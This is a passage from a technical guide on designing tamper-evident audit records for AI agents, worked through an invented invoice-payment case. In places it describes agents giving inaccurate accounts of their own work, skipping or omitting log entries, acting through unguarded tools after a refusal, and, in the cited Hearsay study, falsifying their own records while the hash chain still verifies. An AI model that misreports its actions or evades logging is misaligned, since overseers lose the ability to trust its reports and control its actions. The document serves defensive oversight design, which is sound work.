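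The firm should make one change to Sharif's format and record the authorisation and the result in separate fields. In the current format, "success" means "authorised to proceed" in a record written before the action and "completed as intended" in a record written afterwards. Someone who searches the log for successful payments could therefore count a payment that was approved but never sent.

#### Whether a refusal takes effect

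A refusal is only as effective as the software that enforces it. At the invoice firm, the harness holds the payment call until someone answers, so a refused payment cannot go out by that route. If the agent could also reach the bank through a second tool with its own password, it could still make the payment after a refusal. B therefore requires each record to state whether the component that makes the decision also enforces it.

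Neither arrangement catches an agent that never asks for authorisation. A payment made through an unguarded tool produces no authorisation record, so the firm still has to compare its records with the bank statement. Any payment on the statement without a matching authorisation needs an explanation.

#### Proving that approval came first

If the approval record and the bank's record agree on the amount and the account, they clearly concern the same payment, but someone could have filled in the approval after the payment was made. B calls this agreement "correspondence" and proof that the approval came first "precedence". It recommends that records establishing only correspondence be labelled as such.

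One way to prove the order is to make the payment depend on something that did not exist before the approval. The software generates an unpredictable code when the approver says yes. The payment tool won't run without this code, and the payment record includes it. Anyone reading both records can then see that the approval came first, without trusting either system's clock. The code must work only once, or one approval could cover any number of payments. It must also expire, because it proves the order but not how much time passed between approval and payment.

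#### Writing the record at the start

A request should have a record while it is still waiting for an answer. If the software writes an entry only when a request ends, a stuck request leaves no record. B's rule is to write a record on entering every state that someone may later need to reason about. For the €18,400 request, the firm writes one when it sends the request to the approver. If no later record follows, the reader knows that the request was still open, but not whether anyone was working on it. B acknowledges that no record of this kind can show that.

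B also calls for deadlines to be stated as a rule. An auditor can check "three times the usual answer time of ten minutes", provided the firm wrote the rule down before the request, but can't check "10:32" on its own. If approvers usually take 25 minutes, the firm can also see that its deadline is wrong before blaming them for missing it.

### Fields for what the agent did

**Who acted, and for whom.** The record needs an identifier for the agent that survives restarts, the versions of the agent and its harness, and the person or department it was acting for. Without that last field, payments the agent makes for two departments look identical, and nobody can tell whose budget or authority it used. The record should also name someone who answers for the agent's work. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, make this owner mandatory and reviewers optional. They designed their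 format for software development at JFrog, a software company, and have not reported on its use in operation. The same rule still makes sense for invoices, because every payment should have an owner but most have no reviewer.

**With what permission.** The record should identify both the permission to call the payment tool and the rule that lets the agent pay up to €5,000 without approval, including the rule's version. If the firm raises the limit to €10,000 next month, an auditor who finds a €7,000 payment without an approver needs to know which limit applied when it was made. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) proposes a named owner for the threshold that decides how closely a person reviews a case, and would store that threshold with every record it affects.

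Refusals need a reason code as well. Sharif's draft offers nine, such as a revoked agent or a payee on a sanctions list. None covers an approver who said no or did not answer, so the firm would have to add its own codes for those cases, which the draft allows.

**Inputs.** The record should point to the exact version of each document and database entry the agent used. Sharif goes further to protect privacy, allowing only hashes of inputs and outputs in the record. A hash can confirm that an email is the one the agent read, but it can't recover a deleted email, so the firm needs to keep the originals in a separate store with restricted access. In Sharif's example of a £500 transfer, the amount is readable only because it is entered as the action's estimated cost.

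To make skipped checks visible, the firm can list every check it expects and record a result for each, with "not run" as a possible value. An investigator learns more from "call to old phone number: not run" than from an empty log.

**Model and settings.** Kainan and Hershman separate the model the software requested from the one that produced the response. The two can differ when a general model name points to the current dated version. The settings include the version of the standing instructions and the list of tools available to the agent. Suppose that in October the agent starts accepting bank details from emails. Without these fields, the firm cannot tell whether the cause was a new model, a change in its own instructions or more convincing emails.

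**What it decided.** The firm should record the requested action with its exact arguments, because a summary such as "paid the supplier" would hide a wrong account number. All the published lists except B's also allow for a confidence score. In Sharif's example, the agent approves the transfer with a confidence of 0.97. The score is worth keeping only if the firm has checked how often decisions scored around 0.97 turn out to be right. Without that check, a score from an agent built on a language model may just be a number the model produced on request.

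Recording the reasons for a decision is harder. Solozobov accepts that a log can capture a machine-learning system's inputs and outputs, but not how the model got from one to the other. For such systems, he asks what the system had authority to do rather than which alternatives it considered. This suits the invoice firm, which can prove that the €5,000 rule applied but not why the model relied on an email.

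The result field should be filled in by the system that carried out the action. An agent may report that it paid an invoice when the bank has rejected the payment, so the field should hold the bank's status and reference number. The record should also identify the component that wrote it. Sharif lets agents with weakly verified identities write their own records but recommends a separate component for other agents, because an agent that keeps its own log could leave things out.

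The record should include **whether the action can be undone**. The firm can assign each tool a value of yes, partly or no in advance. Editing a draft is fully reversible, while a bank transfer is at best partly reversible. For important actions, the record should also include how to undo them, the time limit and whom to call, so that staff who discover a fraudulent payment, for example, don't lose time finding this out.

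### Fields for what a person did

An entry that reads "approved by M. Keller, 10:26" shows that someone pressed a button, but not what they knew or checked. Akhtar and Freeman make this criticism of one-click approvals in general.

In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, Phiri (2026) describes a clinician who overrides a confident recommendation from an AI system. She asks whether the hospital could show, six months later, what the clinician saw, the confidence score and model version, what other information was available, and whether intervention was still possible. Royce Priem replies that a system has to record at the time what the clinician saw and whether they could still intervene, because this information is otherwise lost. These are contributors' opinions, and Phiri promotes her own record framework, but Priem's point is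 hard to dispute.

#### What was on the screen

The safest record is a copy of the message as the approver saw it. If that takes too much space or contains too much personal data, the firm can instead save the version of the screen layout and the values that filled it.

This matters because approval messages may contain very little. In AWS's service for building agents, the built-in confirmation step sends the application the function's name and arguments, and the user answers yes or no. For the invoice, the arguments would be the amount, the payee and the account number. The account's age is not an argument of the payment call, so the message would not show that the account is a day old unless the firm added that information. AWS also offers a fuller handover, in which the application receives the whole call and can validate or change it first.

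#### How long it took

Solozobov's schema includes the time between the system's output and the person's action. If an approver is at lunch for 24 minutes and then reviews a payment for 12 seconds, this measure can make the review look thorough. Recording when the request was sent, opened and answered separates waiting time from reading time. Even reading time can understate the review, because the approver may have telephoned the supplier before opening the request.

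#### What they decided and why

A decision record needs more outcomes than "approved" and "refused", because people may also reduce an amount, ask for more information or pass the request to someone else. When a person edits an action, the record should keep both the original and the edited version, as Sharif's and Solozobov's formats do. It should also show whether the person had authority to approve the amount.

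The firm also needs to define whether an approval counts as an override. Solozobov lists "approval" as a type of override, alongside rejection and modification. Suppose the firm sends 20 of its 400 invoices to an approver, who refuses four of them. The override rate is 5% if approvals count as overrides and 1% if only refusals do. The firm can avoid this confusion by recording in one field whether a person reviewed the action and in another whether they changed the outcome.

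Reasons are harder to collect. If every approval requires an explanation, people will type "ok". Solozobov requires a reason whenever someone overrides an automated decision, and people usually have one then. For a risky approval, a specific question works better than an empty box. For example, a reviewer who hasn't made the call will find it hard to answer "Which number did you call to confirm the new account?" without lying.

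In Akhtar and Freeman's design for classifying equipment data, specialist agents submit separate arguments, each with a source, and a human reviewer can accept, reject, modify or add to them. The software then recalculates the outcome. The record keeps rejected arguments and the original text of modified ones, and the decision document holds the scores from before and after the review. An auditor can repeat the calculation without running a model again.

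For the €18,400 payment, the agent might claim that the invoice matches the order and that the new account belongs to the supplier. An approver who rejects the second claim would leave a much more useful record than one who just refuses the payment. The firm could also count how often people reject claims about bank details and change the agent's instructions accordingly. Akhtar and Freeman warn that a correction left in an email never reaches the agent, which then repeats its mistake. Their design does not guarantee careful reading, since a hurried reviewer can accept two claims as easily as one payment. It also takes longer, so it makes sense only for a small share of decisions.

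### A minimum set and an extended set

The firm does not need every field for every decision. It would write about 1,240 records a day, based on about five decisions for each of the 20 large invoices and three for each of the 380 that skip the approver.

Solozobov proposes three levels of detail partly so that record-keeping can keep up with very fast systems. Speed and storage hardly matter for the firm. Even if every record took 20 kilobytes, the top of his estimate for a full record, the firm would produce only about 25 megabytes a day. The better reasons to record fewer fields are that people have to fill in some of them, and that saved screens and documents contain personal and confidential data.

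| Question | Every decision | Added for high-stakes decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted, and for whom? | Record and task identifiers, time, agent and version, department | Accountable owner, component that wrote the record |
| With what permission? | Rule and version; allowed, refused, waiting or expired; reason code | Deadline and the rule behind it, single-use code, what enforces a refusal |
| On what inputs? | References to the exact versions used | Facts the agent accepted, every expected check including those not run, preserved copies |
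| Which model and settings? | Model that answered, version of the instructions | Model requested, tools available |
| What was the decision? | Action and exact arguments | The original, if a person edited it |
| What resulted? | Status and outside reference number | Later changes, such as a returned payment |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, partly or no | Method, time limit and contact |
| What did a person do? | Whether someone reviewed it and what they answered | Screen, three times, authority, checks made and reason |

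The minimum set of fields is larger than the ten Solozobov requires, but the harness can fill in almost all of them automatically. The set includes the model, the rule and the department because even a routine payment would be hard to explain without them.

Choosing what counts as high-stakes takes some care. Reversibility alone will not do, because every bank transfer is hard to reverse and all 400 invoices would qualify. The amount alone will not do either, since a fraudster can change the bank details on a €4,900 invoice. The firm could use the extended set when:

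- the payment exceeds €5,000;
- the supplier is new, or its bank details changed in the past 30 days;
- the agent skipped or failed an expected check;
- the agent asks a person for a decision for any other reason.

The firm has to apply these tests before the decision. If it waits to see which payments someone refuses, the approver will have closed the screen before it saves the details. The firm should also record the extended fields for a small random sample of ordinary payments, so that it can compare the unusual ones with them.

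### The record for the €18,400 payment

In this version of the invented case, the approver says yes and the money goes out. The record covers the request, the approver's answer and the payment. The agent's two earlier decisions, to accept the match and to accept the bank details, have their own records.

```json
{
  "record_id": "inv-20931-pay",
  "task_id": "inv-20931",
  "agent": {"id": "invoice-agent", "version": "3.2", "harness": "1.8"},
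  "on_behalf_of": "accounts-payable",
  "owner": "head-of-finance",
  "model": {"requested": "model-a", "used": "model-a-2026-09-14"},
  "settings": {"instructions": "ap-rules-v41", "tools": "ap-tools-v6"},
  "action": {"tool": "send_payment", "eur": 18400, "payee": "supplier-0877", "account": "ending-4471"},
  "relies_on": {"order_match": "inv-20931-d1", "bank_details": "inv-20931-d2"},
  "checks": {"sanctions_list": "clear", "call_to_old_number": "not_run"},
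  "rule": "payment-limit-v7: over 5000 EUR needs named approver",
  "can_undo": {"value": "partly", "how": "ask bank to recall", "contact": "treasury-desk"},
  "requested_at": "2026-10-06T10:02:11Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-10-06T10:32:11Z",
  "deadline_rule": "3 x usual answer time of 10 minutes",
  "if_no_answer": "do_not_pay",
  "review": {
    "reviewer": "approver-07",
    "authority_eur": 50000,
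    "screen_copy": "screen-88213",
    "shown": ["supplier", "amount", "account", "order_match"],
    "opened_at": "2026-10-06T10:26:40Z",
    "answered_at": "2026-10-06T10:26:52Z",
    "decision": "approved",
    "checks_made": [],
    "reason": "known supplier, matches order"
  },
  "authorisation": {"status": "used", "code": "c7f1-90ab", "enforced_by": "payment-gate"},
  "result": {"status": "accepted_by_bank", "bank_ref": "B-55102", "at": "2026-10-06T10:27:03Z"},
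  "written_by": "payment-gate"
}
```

The first two lines identify this record and the invoice it belongs to. `agent` names the software that made the request, `on_behalf_of` the department it was working for, and `owner` the person responsible for it. `model` records the general model name the firm requested and the dated version it received. `settings` identifies the instructions and tools the agent had at the time.

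`action` contains the payment call. The account number is shortened here for privacy, and the full number is in the restricted store. `relies_on` points to the two earlier decisions, the second of which shows that the agent accepted the new account because of an email. `checks` shows that the sanctions check was clear and that nobody made the phone call.

`rule` records why the agent referred the payment to a person, and `can_undo` gives the next step if the payment turns out to be wrong. The next four lines give the time of the request, the deadline, the reason for the deadline and what happens if nobody replies. The "Z" after each time means UTC, so systems in different countries can compare their entries.

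Inside `review`, `reviewer` is a staff code rather than a name, and `authority_eur` confirms that this person may approve payments of up to €50,000. `screen_copy` points to the saved message, and `shown` lists what it contained, which included the account number but not the fact that the number was a day old. The request waited more than 24 minutes before the approver opened it (`opened_at`), and they answered 12 seconds later (`answered_at`). `decision` is their answer, and the empty `checks_made` means that they reported no checks of their own. `reason` is their explanation, which is reasonable given the information they had.

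`authorisation` shows that the payment used its single-use code and that the payment gate, the part of the harness that holds payment calls, enforced the decision. The code should appear in the record only after use, because anyone who could read an unused code might be able to use it. `result` holds the bank's confirmation. `written_by` shows that the gate, not the agent, wrote the record.

The firm's gate writes this record in stages. It saves everything down to `if_no_answer` at 10:02, before anyone has replied. It then adds the review at 10:26 and the result at 10:27. Each addition is a separate entry with the same identifier, so it doesn't overwrite earlier ones. The version above shows the entries joined.

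If the approver had refused, `decision` would be "refused", `authorisation` would have the status "refused" and no code, and `result` would be "not_sent". If the approver had never opened the message, the `review` block would contain only the approver's code and authority, and at 10:32 the gate would add an entry with the status "expired". In both cases the bank would have no record, so the firm's record would be the only evidence that the agent had tried to pay.

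## Linking records across agents, tools and organisations

The record of the €18,400 payment covers only what happened inside the firm. Suppose that before accepting the new bank details, the invoice agent also asked a supplier-checking service to confirm them, and the service's agent answered "confirmed". The firm's log contains a tool call and its result, and the service's log contains a customer's request and the reply. Both logs are correct, but a reader can't tell from the firm's log what the service checked, or from the service's log that the firm paid €18,400 because of the answer.

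Shared accounts cause a similar problem within a single firm. If three agents all sign in to the accounting system as "ap-service", the system will record that ap-service changed a supplier's account number, but an investigator won't know which agent made the change or who asked for it.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, attribute this problem to logs that capture separate events without linking them to the delegation that led to them. Adding more detail to each log would not help. When Wang and colleagues compare logging systems, they count a system as logging communication only if it records what passes between agents, such as messages and handoffs of work. Recording every model and tool call an agent makes does not meet this criterion.

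### What connects one record to another

Four pieces of information do most of the work:

- a task identifier, which is the same in every record about this invoice, whoever writes it;
- a step identifier, which is different for each step;
- a pointer to the parent step, the one that called this step;
- a delegation chain, which lists who passed authority to whom, starting with a person.

The parent pointer shows what triggered a step, and the delegation chain shows whose authority the step used. If a timer starts the invoice agent every morning, the timer is the parent of the agent's first step. The timer has no authority to spend money, so the delegation chain has to start with the head of finance, who allowed the agent to pay invoices.

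When the invoice agent calls the checking service, the firm could write this record, adapted from an example in Kuehlewind and Birkholz's draft:

```json
{
  "event_id": "del-118",
  "trace_id": "4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736",
  "parent_id": "00f067aa0ba902b7",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-06T10:01:20Z",
  "type": "delegation",
  "delegator": {"type": "agent", "id": "invoice-agent"},
  "delegatee": {"type": "agent", "id": "checking-agent"},
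  "delegation_chain": ["head-of-finance", "invoice-agent", "checking-agent"],
  "scope": ["supplier.confirm_account"],
  "constraints": {"expires_at": "2026-10-06T10:15:00Z"}
}
```

`trace_id` identifies the task, and `parent_id` identifies the step in which the invoice agent made the request. `scope` limits the checking agent to confirming an account, although the invoice agent can also make payments. The draft narrows authority in this way when one agent calls another, and it forbids any participant from removing or reordering the earlier names in the chain.

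### How Trace Context carries the identifiers

The receiving system can only use these identifiers if they arrive with the request. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the body that maintains many of the web's formats, defines a header for this purpose. A header is a line of data that travels with a web request. The one for the supplier check would look like this:

```
traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
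```

The `00` is the format version. The next 32 characters identify the task, and the 16 after that identify the step that sent the request. The final `01` means the sender may have recorded its side of the request.

When the checking service receives the header, it keeps the task identifier, creates an identifier for its own step and stores the sender's step as the parent. If it then calls another system, it sends the same header with its own step in place of the firm's. If the header is missing or malformed, the service creates a new task identifier, so its records are no longer linked to the firm's.

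Trace Context comes from software monitoring, where engineers look for slow or failing requests, and it has several shortcomings for decision records. One is that monitoring systems often keep only a sample of traces. W3C gives one trace in 100 as an example. At that rate, the invoice firm would keep traces for about four of its 400 invoices a day. The firm should therefore put its decision records in a separate store that keeps every one, and copy the task identifier into each record.

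The standard also bans personal information from the header, so the delegation chain has to be sent another way. The header doesn't prove anything about the sender either. W3C warns that an attacker could forge identifiers that collide with real ones, so a matching identifier is a good reason to compare two records but poor evidence that they belong together. The standard covers web requests, so the email with the new bank details carries no such header, and the firm itself has to link it to the task.

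A planned update, Trace Context Level 2, is meant to let the answering system send identifiers back with its response. This would help the invoice firm find out which of the service's steps produced the word "confirmed". W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) lists the update as a Candidate Recommendation, which is not yet a final standard. According to the charter, traces often break because a system along the way loses the identifiers or starts a new trace.

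### The OpenTelemetry conventions are still unfinished

Trace Context passes identifiers between systems but does not define what a record of each step should contain. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose software many companies use to collect traces, has been writing conventions for generative AI. These conventions give common names to operations such as calling an agent or running a tool, so one program can read traces from several suppliers.

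Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the changes from version 1.37 to version 1.41, two of which matter for linking records. Version 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. Version 1.41 split the operation of invoking an agent into two kinds, one for remote calls and one for calls within the same program, so a reader can see that the checking agent ran somewhere else. None of the listed changes concerns who delegated authority to whom.

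The conventions are not stable. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* is labelled "Development", and the project has since moved the work to a separate repository. Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that the new repository still had that label on 21 August and had no official release. In May, Greptime found no public timeline for a stable version.

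An unstable convention can cause an audit to overlook records without anyone noticing. Version 1.37 of the conventions renamed the field for the model's supplier from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a search for the old name misses every record that uses the new one. A firm can still use the conventions if it stores the version number with each record and keeps its own list matching old field names to new ones.

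Adopting them also takes substantial engineering time for each new agent framework, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). The project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can write much of the recording code, with engineers reviewing the plan and the result. That review matters more than usual because a mistake in this code could hide other agents' mistakes.

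Some suppliers now help their customers link records. Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced in October that customers can receive traces of agents running on its platform. Tom Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026) describes the feature as a public beta. This helps a firm whose supplier holds half of the record, but the traces would not show what the checking service did on its own servers.

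### The Agent Auditing Architecture draft

In May 2026, Kuehlewind, of the telecoms company Ericsson, and Birkholz, of the research institute Fraunhofer SIT, posted an Internet-Draft intended to add what Trace Context leaves out. It has three layers.

In the bottom layer, each participant records its own behaviour. The approver's software records approvals and refusals, the agent's side records actions and handoffs, and each service records requests as it received them. If the invoice agent reports that it asked about account 4471 but sent 4417, the checking service's record will show 4417. A separate type of record covers changes in permission, such as a one-off approval or an expired right. Reading these records in order shows what an agent was allowed to do at any moment.

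The middle layer passes the audit context, which contains the task identifier, the parent step and the delegation chain, from one system to the next. Systems can send this context in web headers or inside an access token, a signed credential that a service checks before it acts. In the draft's example, the chain in the audit context is ordinary text that helps people find related records, while the cryptographic proof of delegation is in another part of the token. An investigator who has kept only the text can see the names recorded in it but cannot prove that the head of finance delegated anything.

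The optional top layer helps people decide whether to believe a record. Attestation ties the record to evidence about the software that produced it. A transparency log, which an independent party can run, accepts new entries but never changes old ones, so nobody can later deny that a record existed. The invoice firm probably does not need either for a €90 stationery bill, but it might want both for a large payment that depends on another company's answer.

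The draft is more useful as a list of things to ask suppliers for than as a format to build on. Its field names are placeholders, the further specifications it proposes would have to define the real ones, and it expires on 19 November 2026.

### Giving each agent its own identity

A delegation chain is reliable only if it correctly names the person or agent that acted at each step. Giving an agent an employee's password is the quickest way to connect it to an accounting system, but every log entry then names the employee. If the invoice agent signs in as M. Keller and changes a supplier's bank details while Keller is on holiday, the log attributes the change to Keller. The agent also gains all of Keller's permissions, including some that nobody meant to give it, and the firm cannot withdraw the agent's access without locking Keller out too.

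Kuehlewind and Birkholz treat an agent as a workload (a running piece of software) with its own identifier and credential. The credential normally expires quickly and works only with a secret key that the workload generates and keeps, so a thief who copies the credential alone cannot use it. The key should stay in the harness, out of the model's reach, because an attacker might trick a model into printing a key it can read.

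Under the same proposal, the identity would also carry a label marking the workload as an AI agent, an idea that builds on an earlier draft by McGuinness. A bank could then apply different rules to a request from an agent than to one from an employee or an ordinary program. There is no agreed vocabulary for these labels yet. A dishonest operator could also leave the label off, so the bank can infer very little from a missing label.

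Even when an agent has a separate identity, its records still need a field for the department behind the request. An agent may also start a helper that runs for only ten seconds, but the helper's records have to make sense years later. The firm therefore has to keep a list that links each short-lived identity to the agent version and owner behind it.

If an older accounting package only has accounts for people, the firm can place a gateway between its agents and the package. Each agent signs in to the gateway under its own name. The gateway uses a shared account to access the package and records which agent made each request. This is an example of what Wang and colleagues call boundary interception, which collects records where systems meet without changing either system. As with the payment gate, the agents must have no other way in, so only the gateway should hold the shared password.

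### The €18,400 invoice with both companies' records

A shared task identifier links the records behind the bank details, as shown below. Steps beginning with F are in the firm's log, and steps beginning with C are in the checking service's log.

| Step | Parent | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | None | The invoice agent starts the task under the head of finance's authority |
| F2 | F1 | It reads an email that gives a new account number |
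| F3 | F1 | It asks the checking service to confirm the account |
| C1 | F3 | The checking agent accepts the request |
| C2 | C1 | It writes to the supplier's contact address, and the reply is yes |
| C3 | C1 | It returns "confirmed" with the reference C-7731 |
| F4 | F1 | The invoice agent accepts the account because of the email and C-7731 |

An investigator who compares F2 with C2 finds that the original email and the reply to the checking agent came from the same mailbox. If a fraudster controlled that mailbox, both confirmations came from the fraudster. An investigator with only the firm's own log would probably think the confirmations were independent, because the log lists an email and an outside check as separate grounds for accepting the account.

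The reasons recorded in F4 connect the acceptance to the check, so the firm has to store the service's reference number there. The parent pointers alone would not have connected the two. F4's parent is F1, because the task called it.

If the service ignores the firm's header and starts its own trace, the firm has F1 to F4, the service has C1 to C3, and the two sets share no identifier. If the service runs 50,000 checks a day, about 35 arrive every minute. The service could search by time and account number, provided it kept the number and is willing to look. The search gets harder if the invoice agent sent its request twice because the first answer was slow. There are then two nearly identical checks, perhaps with different answers, and no record of which answer the agent used. If the service had hired another company to write to suppliers, the firm might not know whom to ask.

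A reference number in the service's reply solves much of this without a tracing standard. The firm can use it to ask about the right check, although it does not show the intermediate steps.

### What outside firms may refuse to share

An outside service may have good reasons to ignore or withhold identifiers. An unknown caller could flood it with requests marked for recording, which W3C warns can run up the service's monitoring bill. Buildkite, which runs automated software builds, for example, passes identifiers between its own builds automatically but accepts a customer's `traceparent` header only on request (*Trace propagation across triggered builds*).

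The checking service's operator may also refuse to reveal its methods and data sources, which are what it sells, or to share messages that contain other people's personal data. It might also worry that a detailed record would help a customer sue it over a wrong answer.

Linked records can also reveal a firm's confidential information. Kuehlewind and Birkholz point out that a shared task identifier reveals that a workflow exists and roughly how large it is, the delegation chain reveals who took part, and the parent pointers reveal how the work is organised. W3C calls the privacy risks of its header "theoretical rather than practical", while Kuehlewind and Birkholz say their concerns are not theoretical. These positions are compatible because W3C's header contains only random numbers, while the draft adds names. Knowing who authorises payments, for example, would help a fraudster posing as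 an executive.

Several partial remedies let companies link records while sharing less:

- **An opaque identifier at the border.** The firm replaces the delegation chain with a random code before the request leaves and keeps the key to it. The service never sees the names, but nobody can recover the chain if the firm loses the key or refuses to produce it.
- **A different identifier for each service.** Two services cannot combine what they know about the firm, but an investigator needs the firm's help to combine their records too.
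- **Encryption for a named auditor.** The service carries a chain that it cannot read. The firm has to choose the auditor before anything goes wrong.
- **A hash instead of the content.** The service can later prove which email it relied on without disclosing it today, provided it keeps the original. Registering even a hash with an outside log reveals that an interaction took place at a certain time.

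For the supplier check, the firm could send an opaque identifier. Its contract with the service could require the service to return a reference number, keep the full record for a set period and open it to an auditor if a payment turns out to be fraudulent. The service would not have to explain its methods to every customer, and the firm would know that the evidence exists.

None of this works if the service refuses to record what happened on its side, and Kuehlewind and Birkholz accept that their architecture does not solve this problem. The firm can still log everything it sends and receives, and decide in advance how much weight to give an answer it cannot trace. For a bank account that is one day old, for example, it could disregard a confirmation without a reference number and have someone telephone the supplier on the old number.

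## Protecting, weighing and storing the records

The invoice firm and the checking service each hold part of the evidence about the €18,400. If the money went to a fraudster, each may have a reason to change its part. For instance, a manager at the firm might want the approver's 12-second review to look longer. In a dispute, the record is weak evidence unless someone outside the team that runs the agent can tell whether anyone has edited it.

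### How a hash chain exposes an edit

The usual protection is a hash chain. SHA-256 is a public procedure that turns any data into a digest of 64 characters. The same data always gives the same digest, a change of one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to produce two different records with the same digest. In a chain, every entry after the first contains the digest of the one before it. Sharif's draft gives the formula:

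```
prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N-1))))
```

JCS puts the previous record in a fixed form, with its fields in a set order. SHA-256 then computes a digest of that form, which is written as hexadecimal text. Without the fixed form, a harmless reordering of the fields in a database would change the digest and make the record look tampered with.

The firm's payment gate wrote three entries about the €18,400. The digests below are invented and shortened to four characters.

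| Entry | Content | Digest of the previous entry | Its own digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request sent at 10:02:11 | None | 3fa1 |
| 2 | Opened at 10:26:40, approved at 10:26:52 | 3fa1 | b27c |
| 3 | Bank accepts the payment at 10:27:03 | b27c | e805 |

Suppose the manager changes the opening time in entry 2 to 10:06:40, so that the review seems to have taken 20 minutes. Anyone who recalculates the digest of entry 2 now gets 91de. Entry 3 still contains b27c, so the check fails there.

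The manager can repair this by writing 91de into entry 3. That changes entry 3's own digest from e805 to, say, 07d4, which breaks the link to entry 4, so the manager has to repair every later entry in the same way. The finished log is then consistent, and exposing the forgery requires a record from outside it, such as a note of e805 made before the change.

### What a valid chain leaves open

**An event may be missing.** If an agent makes two payments but the harness records only one, the log can be identical to one from a day with a single payment, so no test of the log alone can tell the two cases apart. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof that if a forbidden action could have happened without changing any record outside the control of the agent and its operators, no sound check can conclude that all actions followed the rules. Signatures do not help, because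 the missing action has no record to sign.

Dai, Yang and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Hearsay* (2026) using aider, a real coding harness. They gave it a hash chain and made it falsify its own record while it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced, but the chain still verified in all 28.

**The end may be missing.** If someone deletes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain, and the payment looks approved but never sent. Sharif's draft recommends a closing entry that gives the number of entries in the session. If someone deletes that too, the session looks as if it crashed, so the firm should investigate every session without a closing entry.

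**Someone may have rebuilt the whole chain.** Sharif estimates that formatting and hashing a record takes about 0.11 milliseconds. At that speed, a person with write access could rebuild a year of the firm's decision records, at 1,240 a day, in under a minute.

### Signatures, witnesses and separate storage

A digital signature makes rebuilding harder. The software signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. Our manager would now need the secret key to change an entry without being detected. If he had it, he could forge the same year of records in about 15 minutes, at Sharif's figure of two milliseconds per entry.

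Who holds the key therefore matters more than how strong the signature is. Sharif's basic procedure uses the agent's own key, which does little to protect against the people who run the agent. In the draft's alternative, a separate component, such as the payment gate, signs with its own key. This is better for the firm, which could put its security team in charge of that key and keep it from the accounts department.

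An outside witness is a party that keeps a copy of the latest digest. Each evening, the gate could send its digest to the firm's external auditor, who learns nothing about the payments from it. If anyone later rewrites an entry from before that evening, the recalculated digest will not match the auditor's copy. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes the design of an authorisation service for agents, states that someone with full control of the service's database could rewrite the entire chain, and that only an outside copy would reveal the change.

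The log can still be altered between two copies. If the digest goes out at 18:00, someone has more than seven hours to rewrite the record of the 10:27 payment. For payments above €5,000, the firm could instead ask a timestamping service to sign each digest together with the time. Sharif puts the delay at 50 to 200 milliseconds per request, which is trivial for 20 payments a day. The timestamp proves that the entry existed by 10:27, but not that the approver opened the message at the recorded time.

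Some designs publish their digests on a blockchain, a ledger with so many copies that no single party can easily change it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) does this, but says it does not guarantee that every event reaches the recorder. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also uses a blockchain, but says timestamping services and other public logs may provide similar protection. For the invoice firm, an auditor with no stake in the payments is probably enough. If the firm only kept an append-only log on its own servers, outsiders would still have to trust the firm, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* points out.

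| What someone does | Chain alone | Chain with signatures | Digest held by a witness | Record by an independent system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits one entry | Exposed, unless they recalculate the later digests | Exposed, unless they hold the key | Exposed, if the witness already had the digest | Exposed, if the system recorded the same fact |
| Deletes the last entries | Not exposed | Not exposed | Exposed, if the witness already had the digest | Exposed, if the events passed through it |
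| Rewrites everything | Not exposed | Exposed, unless they hold the key | Exposed back to the last digest sent | Exposed where the two accounts differ |
| Never records an event | Not exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed | Exposed, if the event passed through it |

The agent should not have access to the storage, since with write access it could accidentally damage its own record. Sharif recommends keeping two copies, a searchable one for daily work and an append-only one controlled by a different party, such as a compliance team or an auditor, and having software compare them every hour or every day. *Critical Controls*, guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends read-only access for all users, a log of any necessary changes, and a log of who accesses the logging system.

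It also advises deciding in advance what each component does when logging fails, such as shutting down or keeping entries locally and sending them later. The invoice agent could continue looking up purchase orders while keeping entries locally, but the gate should hold payments, because the firm will later be unable to explain a payment made without an entry.

### Whose record to believe

An intact record can still be wrong. How much to trust it depends mostly on who wrote it and whether that party could have left something out.

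| Source | In the invoice case | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The receiving system | The bank's statement | That the payment arrived, with its amount and account | It shows whose credentials sent the payment, not which agent or why |
| The harness | The tool call, the rule and the approval | What the model requested and what the software did with it | A fault or its operator can remove or change entries |
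| The agent itself | "I confirmed the new account with the supplier" | That the model produced this sentence | The confirmation may never have happened |

The receiving system's log comes first because neither the agent nor its operators can edit it. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, likewise advises firms affected by agents' actions to keep that log away from the agent and to treat the agent's account of itself as a claim.

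The ranking applies to each fact separately, not to the file as a whole. The bank is the best source on whether the money moved, but it has no information about what the approver saw, so the firm depends on its own software for that.

Zhao gives an example in which an independent source shows a discrepancy but not its cause. A mail gateway records four external emails from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The invoice firm would have the same problem if its bank statement showed a payment that its log did not. Giving the agent separate bank credentials would narrow down the possible causes.

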